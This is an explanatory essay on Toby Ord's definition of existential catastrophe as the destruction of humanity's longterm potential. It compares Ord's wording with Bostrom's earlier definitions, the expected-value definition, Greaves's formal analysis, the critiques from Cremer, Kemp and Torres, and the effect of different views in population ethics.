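# Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe: the destruction of humanity's longterm potential

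## What Ord's definition says and where it came from

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on the threats to humanity from nature and from its own technology, the moral philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Longterm potential means, roughly, what humanity or its descendants could still achieve, given the futures that remain open. Any event that destroys this potential counts, whether or not anyone dies. Examples include extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors could never rebuild, and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

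An existential risk is the risk that such a catastrophe will happen. The two differ as a fire hazard differs from a fire, but writers on the subject often confuse them. In *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, the research group Convergence Analysis gives an example from a model of pandemics. The modellers assumed that each global pandemic from a certain kind of research had a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk". Read literally, that can't be right, because any global pandemic carries at least a tiny risk of killing everyone. The modellers presumably meant the chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

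### Bostrom's two versions

Ord's wording condenses two earlier definitions by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Beard and Torres (2024) write in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* that before Bostrom, scientists and novelists mostly worried about one threat at a time, such as fallout, nuclear winter or an asteroid, and feared extinction and the fall of civilisation. Bostrom put all the threats into a single category and defined it by what humanity would lose.

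The idea of potential came from a comparison with individual lives. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity. People can recover from an "endurable" harm, such as a stolen car or a recession, or find ways to cope with it. A "terminal" harm either kills its victims or cripples them for good, so that they lose most of "their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to". Bostrom's personal examples were death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison. Existential risks are both global and terminal, with an adverse outcome that would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition is modelled on the prisoner serving life. Bostrom had earlier announced a draft of the paper on the Foresight Institute's website, in *Paper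 Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. There he wrote of ways humankind could "have its potential permanently destroyed", which is closer to Ord's phrase than the published wording is.

Bostrom divided the bad outcomes into four classes, taking the names partly from T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, such as a nuclear war or the release of an engineered virus. In a crunch, people survive but never reach what Bostrom called posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and greater mental powers. This could happen if civilisation collapsed when the easily mined coal and ore had already run out, or if a stable world government stopped progress. In a shriek, a posthuman society arises but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and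 desirable, for instance because one human mind, copied into a computer, outgrew all the others and arranged everything to its own taste. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but competition gradually wears away what people value, because minds that spend nothing on play or other unproductive pursuits crowd out those that do.

Bostrom conceded that nobody can tell which worlds are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. In one of his examples, a large part of what makes a posthuman world desirable is that people now alive get to live in it. Even a smooth transition would then be a shriek if it took eighty years, because nearly all of those people would be dead by the end. Bostrom did not try to settle what is desirable.

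Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) rewrote both the definition and the classes. He now defined an existential risk as one that threatens intelligent life from Earth with "premature extinction" or with "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes the case in which humanity survives until the universe winds down and then dies out, which Bostrom calls an existential success. The 2002 paper had already said that such an ending should not count, though only the word "adverse" in its definition excluded it. "Desirable" makes explicit that the potential is for something good.

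Bostrom defined the new classes in terms of technological maturity, a level of capability, instead of posthumanity, a kind of being. Technological maturity means economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In human extinction, humanity ends before it reaches that level. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches it, because civilisation collapses for good, progress levels off, or collapse and recovery repeat in a cycle. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", such as a rich, capable future run by machines without consciousness, where nobody can enjoy the wealth. In subsequent ruination, which Bostrom added for completeness, humanity reaches maturity but then loses its good prospects, most likely to a hostile outside intelligence.

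In principle, an observer could identify the first two classes in this scheme without judging which futures are good, but identifying flawed realisation and subsequent ruination requires that judgement. The revision also split up the old "whimpers" category, with erosion through competition becoming a form of flawed realisation and conquest by aliens moving to subsequent ruination.

### Ord's simplification and the three types

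Ord kept the core of Bostrom's 2013 definition and cut nearly everything else. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, judges the two definitions essentially equivalent. Ord doesn't need to mention extinction, because if humanity dies out, its potential is destroyed too. He uses "humanity" as shorthand for the more accurate but more cumbersome phrase about intelligent life from Earth. He omits "permanent", though his discussion shows that he intends it. He can also omit "premature", because he doesn't count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity dies out after fulfilling its potential.

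The loss of "desirable" matters more, because the definition no longer specifies what the potential is for. Ord left this open deliberately and declined to define exactly how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential, although he and Owen Cotton-Barratt had explored a definition based on expected value in a 2015 report.

Ord's definition also leaves out technological maturity. Losing our potential, he writes, means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and he sorts the catastrophes by which feature of the future becomes fixed. The result may be a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia). The two schemes don't match exactly, because Bostrom classifies catastrophes by how far humanity's technology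 had developed when things went wrong, while Ord considers only the end state.

| Outcome | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity dies out in a sudden disaster | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Civilisation falls and never recovers | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse |
| Technology stops for good near today's level | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable dystopia (an awkward fit) |
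| Technology matures, but the world is fixed in a poor form | Shriek | Flawed realisation | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| A promising advanced civilisation decays or falls | Whimper | Flawed realisation or subsequent ruination | Depends on the end state |

Ord further divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists these kinds as undesired, enforced and desired. An undesired dystopia results from many people's separate actions. Shortform, a book-summary service, gives the example of competition for the lowest costs and highest incomes that leaves most of the population in bleak conditions on very low wages. A small group imposes an enforced dystopia on everyone else, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

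Ord gives three examples of desired dystopias, which Convergence Analysis quotes. In one, people never recognise some form of harm or injustice, and so keep inflicting it. In another, a single fundamentalist religion becomes permanently fixed. In the third, people deliberately replace themselves with something they don't realise is much less valuable, such as machines incapable of feeling. This is also Bostrom's example of a flawed realisation. Most inhabitants of a desired dystopia would see nothing wrong with it, so calling it a catastrophe requires a standard other than their own satisfaction.

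### Qualifications to the short sentence

Ord's definition excludes catastrophes mainly by requiring that the loss of potential be permanent. He says "new dark ages" for humanity or the natural world would be terrible but would not qualify. Bostrom made the same distinction in 2002, classing even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

The destruction doesn't have to be total. Ord includes a permanent collapse after which some very minor kinds of flourishing remain possible, and cases where a remote chance of recovery is left. He gives no figure, saying only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Convergence Analysis would prefer the definition to say the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, since readers could easily take "destruction" to mean complete destruction. A commenter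 replied that Ord presumably wanted to be brief and that the extra words weren't worth it. Under either wording, an event that destroyed a fifth of humanity's potential would not be an existential catastrophe, however large the loss in absolute terms.

Ord uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. In a passage that Convergence Analysis reproduces in a companion post, he says that he does not think only humans count, and that the value of what people do depends partly on its effects on animals and the rest of nature. He singles out humans because they are the only beings known to be "responsive to moral reasons and moral argument", and so the only ones who can look at the world and try to do what is best. Bostrom similarly argues in the 2013 paper that it need not be a catastrophe if our species evolved or redesigned itself until it was no longer *Homo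 sapiens*, and that permanently blocking such a change might itself be a catastrophe.

The two phrasings differ if humans die out and another intelligent species later evolves on Earth. That species would be intelligent life originating on Earth, but it would not descend from humanity, which is why Convergence Analysis prefers "humanity or its descendants". Tying the term to one lineage means that an existential catastrophe might, in theory, not be so bad, if unrelated moral agents went on to make good use of the universe. Bostrom accepts a similar consequence, since his 2013 definition counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that some theories of value would regard as fairly benign.

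Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity's potential is lost, even if the visible damage comes much later. His main example is climate change. He does not expect it to destroy humanity this century, but he thinks people alive now might make a later disaster almost inevitable, in which case this century would still be "the time when humanity's potential is destroyed". His estimates of risk over the next hundred years likewise include catastrophes with delayed effects if "the point of no return" falls within the century. An existential catastrophe can therefore be slow and go unnoticed, and people might live comfortably for generations after it has happened.

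### Fixing the present for good

Ord's definition also covers cases in which nothing gets worse. He argues that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, an event that locked in the present state would be an existential catastrophe. His example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. Bostrom's plateauing is nearly the same case.

Ord grants that it may seem strange to call something a catastrophe merely because it falls far short of the best. He answers by comparing this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time and may be perfectly happy, but the choice may already have fixed a catastrophic outcome for the rest of the child's life. The harm is the gap between the life the child will have and the life they could have had.

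The comparison is useful but limited. Everybody has met educated adults and so knows what the child is missing, but nobody has seen a species reach its potential. The analogy supports Ord's conditional claim that if humanity's potential is far greater than its present, then remaining permanently at the present level would be a catastrophe. Whether the potential is that great needs a separate argument, and Bostrom offers a numerical one. A billion people living on Earth for the billion years it may remain habitable would live 10¹⁸ years in total. Bostrom's lower bound for biological humans spread across the reachable universe is 10³⁴ years of life. A civilisation that never left Earth would therefore reach about one part in 10¹⁶ of that total, even if it lasted the full billion years. This argument assumes that the value of lives adds up, which Bostrom adopts as a simplification and other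 philosophers dispute.

The case also fits poorly into the list of three types. A world stuck at its present level has people and civilisation, and few people would describe it as having little or no value. It counts as a dystopia only if "little" means little compared with what might have been.

### Disasters that allow recovery

A disaster could kill billions of people and still not be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilisation is a few thousand years old and might have a billion years ahead of it. Ord's definition also puts the boundary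 between the two wars, provided the survivors of the first recover. That war would leave about seventy million of the seven billion or so people alive when Ord wrote, and if their descendants rebuilt civilisation, humanity's longterm potential would be largely intact.

The usual term for this wider class of dangers is global catastrophic risk, which Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković use loosely for any risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. The class includes a worldwide collapse that people can reverse, according to the EA Forum's entry on existential catastrophe. It also includes Covid, which may have killed more than 25 million people but was not an existential risk, as Ord says in *The Precipice Revisited*.

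Whether humanity recovers separates global catastrophes from existential ones. Bostrom argues that one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse of global civilisation, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain what would stop them. He suggests that the obstacle could be the loss of a resource that recovery depends on, irreversible degeneration of the human gene pool, or a discovery that lets tiny groups bring civilisation down and that nobody can erase. Without such an obstacle, the war that kills 99% of people is a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

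## Loss of potential or loss of expected value

When a disaster happens, it is usually uncertain whether humanity will recover. The survivors of a great war might rebuild, and the subjects of a tyranny might overthrow it. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, published five years before *The Precipice*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) proposed a definition that accounts for this uncertainty and doesn't mention potential. They arrived at it by testing older definitions on two imaginary regimes.

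In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example A, a totalitarian regime takes control of Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, with no chance of escape. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and everyone dies. If an existential catastrophe is the end of our descendants' existence, it happens at the eruption. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord think most of the damage came with the takeover, because after that it was only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity. Bostrom's definition fits their view, since it includes the permanent and drastic destruction of potential, which happens at the takeover.

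Example B is the same except that humanity has a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's definition gives no clear answer in this case. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out an event that people have the same reasons to prevent. If it is one, and humanity later escapes, the loss wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that "potential isn't binary", since the regime curtails it without eliminating it.

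They therefore define an existential catastrophe as any event that brings about "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability, and "value" stands for whatever we care about. Under this definition, the takeover in Example B counts as a catastrophe from the start, even if humanity later escapes, because it makes nearly all the good futures very unlikely.

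### What "potential" might measure

Ord nevertheless returned to "potential" in 2020, and his later paper *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* still describes existential risks in terms of "irrevocably destroying" it. In a 2019 talk, *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he treated potential as a range of open futures. Extinction eliminates every possibility but one, and a self-perpetuating tyranny leaves "just a narrow range of terrible futures remaining and no way out". Asked about the talk's emotional language, he said he had favoured framings that seem obvious and natural over "maths-y" ones, which may partly explain why he dropped expected value from the definition.

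Ord sketches two ways to measure the range of futures open to humanity in an endnote to *The Precipice*, which *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) quotes. The simple way is to equate humanity's potential with the value of the best future still open to it. The other accounts for how hard each future is to achieve, by equating potential with the expected value of the future if humanity followed "the best possible policy".

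Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, rejects both. Her counterexample to the first is a "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", which is Example B with a probability added. A global regime's structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but people have around a 1% chance of overthrowing it. The best future still open to humanity is as good as it was before the takeover, so humanity has lost nothing on this measure. That can't be what Ord intends, since he allows an existential catastrophe to leave a remote chance of recovery.

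Greaves also doubts that any future becomes strictly impossible, since even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom. The first measure could be limited to realistic possibilities, but whether a possibility is realistic depends on its probability. Once probabilities matter, it is natural to weigh futures by them instead of sorting them into open and closed.

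The best-policy measure does use probabilities. Greaves objects that many scenarios people worry about are catastrophes because humanity isn't expected to follow anything like the best policy. A permanent global dictatorship is one example, and a measure that assumes ideal conduct fails to count it.

How damaging this objection is depends on whose conduct the assumption covers. If "humanity" includes the dictators, the best policy is for them to resign, so even the most secure regime barely reduces humanity's potential. If "humanity" includes only their subjects, a regime that nobody could overthrow still destroys that potential, and the objection applies only to regimes that people could overthrow but probably won't.

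The best-policy measure fits one ordinary use of the word "potential". A gifted student who never studies has wasted her potential but hasn't lost it. *“Disappointing Futures” Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* describes a civilisation that "putters around on earth" for a few billion years, without collapse or tyranny, until the sun expands. The essay calls it debatable whether such a future is an existential catastrophe. On the best-policy measure, this civilisation could keep most of its potential for a very long time and never use it, but its expected value would be low once it became clear that people would stay on Earth.

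Greaves concludes that "potential" is best understood as expected value, and that a definition would be less confusing if it used "expected value" instead.

### One takeover on three measures

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flourishing future is worth 100 and any other future, including extinction, is worth 0. Humanity's chance of flourishing is 60% until a regime takes over the world and cuts it to 1%. Under the best possible policy, the chance would have been 90% before the takeover and would be 50% after it. Later, either the last hope of escape disappears or people escape and regain their old prospects.

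| Situation | Expected value | Best open future | Expected value under the best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the takeover | 60 | 100 | 90 |
| Under the regime, with a 1% chance of escape | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| After the last hope disappears | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After an escape | 60 | 100 | 90 |

The takeover destroys more than 98% of expected value. It destroys 44% of the best-policy figure, so it is hard to say that very little remains by that measure. It destroys none of the value of the best open future. If potential means the best open future, the whole catastrophe happens on the day the last 1% disappears, perhaps centuries after the regime took power.

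On the expected-value definition, a second existential catastrophe happens that day, because humanity loses all the expected value it had left. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this result. The first catastrophe is far worse, since it removes 59 points and the second removes 1. Both qualify because the definition depends on the share of the remaining value that an event removes.

The definition also depends on how good humanity's prospects were to begin with. Someone who put the chance of flourishing at only 1.5% before the takeover would see it fall by a third, and would have to deny that the takeover was an existential catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that a definition by expected value needs premises about the current expected value of the future. The essay also notes a difficulty with a definition by potential, since a very good future may count as open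 however improbable it is. Because Ord leaves "potential" unspecified, people with very different forecasts can use the same word, but they have no way to settle a case like this one.

### Existential eucatastrophe and existential hope

If people escape the regime, expected value rises from 1 to 60. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event an existential eucatastrophe if it leaves much more expected value than there was before, and they call the chance of such an event existential hope. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's main historical example is the origin of life, which may have made the expected value of Earth's future much greater. They also include the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence, to the extent that these weren't inevitable, and more generally, passing any "great filter", a step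 that few planets or civilisations get past.

Greaves suggests the industrial revolution as another past example and the successful settlement of space as a possible future one. She requires the increase to be at least comparable to the whole existing expected value of humanity's future.

The best-open-future measure does not allow for such events. Greaves assumes that a future that was impossible earlier cannot become possible later, so the value of the best open future can fall or stay the same but never rise. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find a related oddity in Bostrom's definition, which compares the world with the most optimistic future it could reach, so that every failure to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. A planet where life might have arisen but didn't would be undergoing a catastrophe for billions of years. They think it is more natural to talk about events than about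 things that fail to happen.

It is less clear that pursuing existential hope differs in practice from reducing existential risk. Suppose, on the same invented scale, that humanity's whole future depends on one event with a 50% chance of happening. Expected value rises from 50 to 100 if the event happens and falls to 0 if it doesn't, so anything that makes the event more likely both reduces the risk and increases the hope. The two differ only when the odds are lopsided. If the event were 99% likely, expected value could rise only from 99 to 100 but could still fall to 0, so there would be a risk without much hope.

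Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that people increase existential hope when they try to make the world robust against whatever obstacles arise. Greaves finds the connection obscure, and she seems right. If the obstacles are further dangers of catastrophe, preparing for them is a general way of reducing existential risk.

### How much value must go

A definition could also use actual value instead of expected value. Greaves considers counting as an existential catastrophe any event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. The dictatorship with the escape hatch would then be a catastrophe only if nobody ever got out, and people living under the dictatorship could never be certain whether it was one.

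This version also allows trivial acts to count as existential catastrophes. Suppose you help somebody across the road, and the delay changes which people are later born, which leads a century later to a permanent dictatorship that nobody could have predicted. Greaves thinks it "arguably a little strange" to call your help an existential catastrophe, but she sees no practical harm in doing so, because refusing to help could just as easily have had such an effect.

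One fix would be to count only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami were part of the tsunami. But most of the harm in an existential catastrophe is spread over the whole future, so this would exclude the central cases. Another fix is to count only reasonably predictable losses, but then it is simpler to use expected value.

Greaves also fixes what the lost fraction is a fraction of. She takes the expected value of humanity's future to be the amount that would be lost if humanity immediately but painlessly died out. This leaves out value that has nothing to do with us, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet, and it removes any need for an absolute zero on the scale of value. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

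E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

Here V is value, p is the set of probabilities before the event, and E[V, p] is the expected value they give. X is immediate painless extinction, p_C and p_X are the probabilities adjusted for C or X happening, and α is a large fraction below 1. In words, C must reduce expected value by more than the fraction α of the reduction that painless extinction would cause. Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. In the invented example, the takeover lowers expected value by 59 out of a possible 60, which is above both thresholds. The best-policy figure falls by 40 out of 90, which is below both.

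*No Easy Eutopia* similarly uses extinction to define quantities of value. A eutopia, or ideal future, is more than twice as good as another future if a coin toss between eutopia and near-term extinction would be better than having the other future for certain. Scores such as 100 and 0 can thus represent choices between gambles.

The inequality also covers outcomes worse than extinction. If a regime were certain to fill the future with torture worth −100, its arrival would reduce expected value from 60 to −100, a loss of 160, compared with 60 for extinction. A measure of how much good remains achievable could treat the two alike, since no good is achievable after either. But the benchmark presupposes that early extinction would be enormously bad, and Greaves says that people who doubt this need a different benchmark.

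### Which probabilities count

The formula doesn't specify where the probabilities come from or how C should change them. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which reflect how strongly an evaluator's evidence supports each possible future. Checking whether these fall after the event would not work for extinction, the clearest case, because no evaluator would be left to update them. She therefore asks what the expected value would be on the supposition that C happens.

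Greaves tests ways of making this supposition with a case called "secret lock-in". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to win within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only its inner core knows this. Suppose humanity then finds out. Greaves's intuition is that the takeover was the catastrophe, and that the discovery merely informs people of it.

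The usual way to adjust probabilities is conditioning, which means ruling out every possible world where the event doesn't happen and rescaling the rest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that on humanity's evidence before the discovery, the regime has a 10% chance of being permanent, and humanity has a 50% chance of flourishing if it isn't. Expected value is then 0.9 × 50, or 45. In nearly all the worlds where people find convincing evidence of permanence, the regime really is permanent. Conditioning on the discovery therefore brings expected value close to 0, and the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

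Counterfactual imaging gives a different answer. It moves the probability of each world without the discovery to the worlds that might have resulted if the discovery had happened, keeping the earlier history fixed. The probability of a world where the regime can fall moves to worlds where it can still fall but people have found misleading evidence. The probability of permanence therefore stays at 10% and the expected value at about 45. The expected value would drop only if the discovery itself caused harm, for instance by making the resistance give up.

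The same contrast appears in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory where a choice can be strong evidence that a predictor has already put money in a box, without causing it to be there. Greaves prefers imaging because it tracks what an event causes, but she doesn't argue strongly for it. Calling the discovery a catastrophe wouldn't lead anyone to waste resources on preventing it, since plausibly no one can make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely.

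Using evidential probabilities makes it hard to count past events as existential catastrophes. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known it ever since. For someone judging in 2023, the takeover is already part of the evidence, so neither conditioning nor imaging on it changes the probabilities, and it seems not to be an existential catastrophe. Greaves answers that it was one relative to the evidence people had before it happened. She adds that theories of scientific confirmation must somehow solve the same problem for evidence scientists already have.

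Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind, which avoid both difficulties. The objective chance of escape falls when the regime secures itself, whether or not anyone notices, and the later discovery doesn't lower it further. But the definition then has to specify which objective probabilities it uses. They can't be those of fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future has had a probability of 1 all along and no event ever changes expected value. Greaves considers the chances used in larger-scale descriptions of the world, as when President Kennedy put the odds of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even". But chemistry, psychology and political science are all larger-scale than physics, so unless one level of description is privileged, whether an event is a catastrophe depends on the level chosen.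 Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities to avoid this complication.

Defining existential catastrophe in terms of objective chances wouldn't require defining existential risk that way too. In 2002, Bostrom called the first atomic test an existential risk because some people at the time feared it would ignite the atmosphere, even though this was physically impossible. He argued that a subjective probability was enough because people have to base decisions on what they know. One can accept his argument and still hold that whether a catastrophe has occurred is an objective matter.

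### Large losses that end

The inequality does not require a loss to last. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who, in the 21st century, creates more people than are expected to live from 2200 onwards and tortures them throughout their lives. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and the world returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, the loss of expected value is as great as in extinction, so the episode satisfies the inequality, even though humanity's prospects in 2200 are as good as they would have been without it.

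Greaves would exclude this case by requiring a permanent loss, since the dangers that worry people reduce the value of the whole future. She grants that the case is unrealistic. Excluding the sadist's episode makes it a different kind of disaster from extinction, but no less bad. The requirement also needs careful wording, because the value lost to the torture never comes back and so is, in a sense, lost permanently. Greaves instead asks, at every later time, whether a large fraction of the value from that time onwards is missing. This test excludes the sadist's episode because no large fraction is missing after 2200.

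If that question is about what actually happens, Example B is a problem again. If people escape the regime, the value of the future recovers from then on, and the takeover turns out not to have been an existential catastrophe. To count the takeover as one, the test has to use humanity's prospects at the time of the takeover. The regime had by then lowered the expected value of every later century, including those in which people might eventually be free.

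## Who decides which futures are worth having

In the hypothetical takeover, a flourishing future scored 100 and every other future scored 0. The result depended on those scores, which somebody had to choose. Someone who gave 90 to a long, quiet future of subsistence farming would judge the permanent loss of industry quite differently. Ord's critics start from the point that nobody can say an event destroyed humanity's potential without a view about which futures are good.

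Torres made this objection to Bostrom's definition in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), five years before *The Precipice*. Transhumanists, who want technology to carry people beyond their present biology, may measure potential by productivity, population and information processing. An anarcho-primitivist might reply that humanity reaches its full potential when it goes back to hunting and gathering. Torres says that no "facts of the matter" could settle the dispute. The examples don't prove this, since people can disagree about a question that has an answer. But the disagreement alone causes trouble for the definition, because Ord would count a collapse that ended farming forever as an existential catastrophe, while the primitivist would see it as a return to the way people should live.

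Torres also describes a case that Bostrom's definition seems to get wrong. Someone copies a religious extremist's mind into a computer, where it multiplies and makes itself vastly more intelligent. It kills every human being, and its copies then settle the cosmos and live happily. Under Bostrom's definition, this is not an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life from Earth has survived and, by transhumanist standards, fulfilled its potential. Torres tentatively suggests defining the victims as the people now alive or any future population "that we care about". This gives the verdict most people would want, but it makes the definition depend on the speaker's values.

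### Cremer and Kemp's case

The fullest version of the objection comes from two researchers who worked inside the field, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Cremer was at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge when they posted the first draft of *Democratising Risk* (2021). In the later version (2024), they argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk from the start.

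Cremer and Kemp find three moral assumptions in what they call the techno-utopian approach. Transhumanism holds that there is value in exploring posthuman ways of living, which may be better than ours. Total utilitarianism holds that people should maximise the total amount of well-being, whoever has it and whenever they live. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations people ought to choose whatever they expect to have the best effects on the far future. Under these assumptions, a vast, technologically mature civilisation is the future to protect, and any failure to reach it is a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp present the approach as an ideal type and don't claim that every author accepts all of it.

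Cremer and Kemp offer thin evidence that few people share the outlook. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, with a median age in the early thirties. Those figures describe only philosophers and the members of one association, and Cremer and Kemp say that nobody knows how many other people would accept transhumanist ideas. They also grant that an unpopular view may be true, but they worry that a field with rich donors and growing influence on governments relies so heavily on one such view.

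Cremer and Kemp make a stronger case with an example. Bostrom's scheme puts extinction in a nuclear war in the same category as a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp suspect many people would find it strange to treat these as morally equivalent. Two outcomes can belong to one category without being equally bad, but on Bostrom's figures for the reachable universe, both would forfeit almost all of humanity's potential.

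Cremer and Kemp accept that Ord's wording is, at least in theory, more neutral, but they object to how he applies it. He counts the permanent loss of civilisation as a catastrophe, but they say he doesn't explain why farming, cities or states would bring humanity closer to its potential. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not find a future without industry abhorrent. They see an advantage in Bostrom's open transhumanism, because readers can recognise and reject it, whereas an abstract definition can hide a researcher's assumptions.

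They therefore propose dividing the subject. "Extinction ethics" would cover how good or bad human extinction would be, and "existential ethics" would cover how good or bad different forms of society would be. Separately, scientists would study what makes global catastrophes and human extinction more or less likely. An epidemiologist could then estimate the chance of a pandemic killing everyone without first deciding how bad that would be. The division would also discourage journalists from the common mistake of reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

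Cremer and Kemp say that risk analysis will always contain some values, and the proposal doesn't remove them altogether. It also keeps the idea of a dystopia. They suggest starting with the dystopias that most theories of value would reject, which is easier than agreeing on an ideal.

### Torres on the utopia behind the word

In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), Torres attacks the ideal of fulfilling "our potential", which Torres writes means subjugating nature, maximising economic productivity, replacing humanity with a posthuman species and filling the universe with happy simulated people. Any disaster that humanity survives looks trivial compared with a future that large. Bostrom had described the world wars and the Black Death as "mere ripples" in the big picture. Torres fears that this view gives the rich an excuse to neglect global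 poverty and climate change. Ord puts the chance of climate change causing an existential catastrophe at only 1 in 1,000.

Much of this portrait comes from Bostrom, and some of it lacks context. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three, and four", but Bostrom's sentence limits the claim to standard utilitarians. In *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, a reply to a short book by Torres on the same theme, Haydn Belfield agrees with many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that they do not apply to Ord's formulation. In his 2019 talk, Ord spoke of exploring billions of worlds, but also of ending disease, poverty and injustice, and said he gives part of his income to global health charities.

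Torres's conclusion about priorities also depends on two premises that Ord's definition doesn't include: that the well-being of possible future people can be added together, and that it counts as much as the well-being of people alive today.

### How population ethics changes the verdicts

Those premises belong to population ethics, which asks how the value of an outcome depends on how many people will exist and who they are. Total utilitarianism is one answer. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. A third view gives reducing suffering much more weight than increasing happiness. The writer's own table illustrates how simple versions of these views would judge three outcomes.

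| View | Painless extinction | Permanent stagnation at today's level | Permanent totalitarian rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total utilitarian | An enormous loss, if future lives would on balance be good | An enormous loss compared with a much larger or happier future, but better than extinction if lives stay good | An enormous loss, and worse than extinction if most lives are worse than no life |
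| Person-affecting | Bad for people now alive, who lose the rest of their lives, but no further loss | Bad only for people now alive who would have gained from progress | Bad for people now alive, and for later subjects if their lives are worse than no life |
| Priority to reducing suffering | Possibly an improvement, because human suffering ends | Bad because suffering continues, but perhaps better than a larger future with more of it | The worst of the three |

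Stagnation matters little on the person-affecting view because progress changes who meets whom and which children they have. The people of a stagnant twenty-sixth century would never have been born if progress had continued, so stagnation leaves none of them worse off.

Ord was once drawn to this way of thinking. A review of *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books quotes his admission that he "sometimes took comfort" in the thought that humanity's destruction might not be bad at all. The review found his case for caring about the long-term future incomplete.

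The differences matter for Greaves's definition, under which an event is an existential catastrophe if the loss of value is more than, say, nine-tenths of the loss from painless extinction. This works as intended for a total utilitarian who expects a good future. On the person-affecting view, however, the loss from extinction is only the remaining lives of the people now alive. A plague that killed 95% of them would exceed the threshold even if the survivors soon rebuilt everything, unless a separate requirement of permanence excluded it.

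The formula fails for someone who thinks extinction would be an improvement. Suppose extinction would raise expected value by 20. The loss from extinction is then −20, and the threshold for an existential catastrophe is nine-tenths of that, or −18. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is more than −18, so it counts as an existential catastrophe.

Greaves leaves open which benchmark people should use if they think extinction wouldn't be bad, because it depends on their reasons. If their reason is the harm humans do to animals, for example, they could measure catastrophes against the intrinsic value of human lives alone. She expects most of them to still want some concept of existential catastrophe, one that includes a permanent totalitarian takeover.

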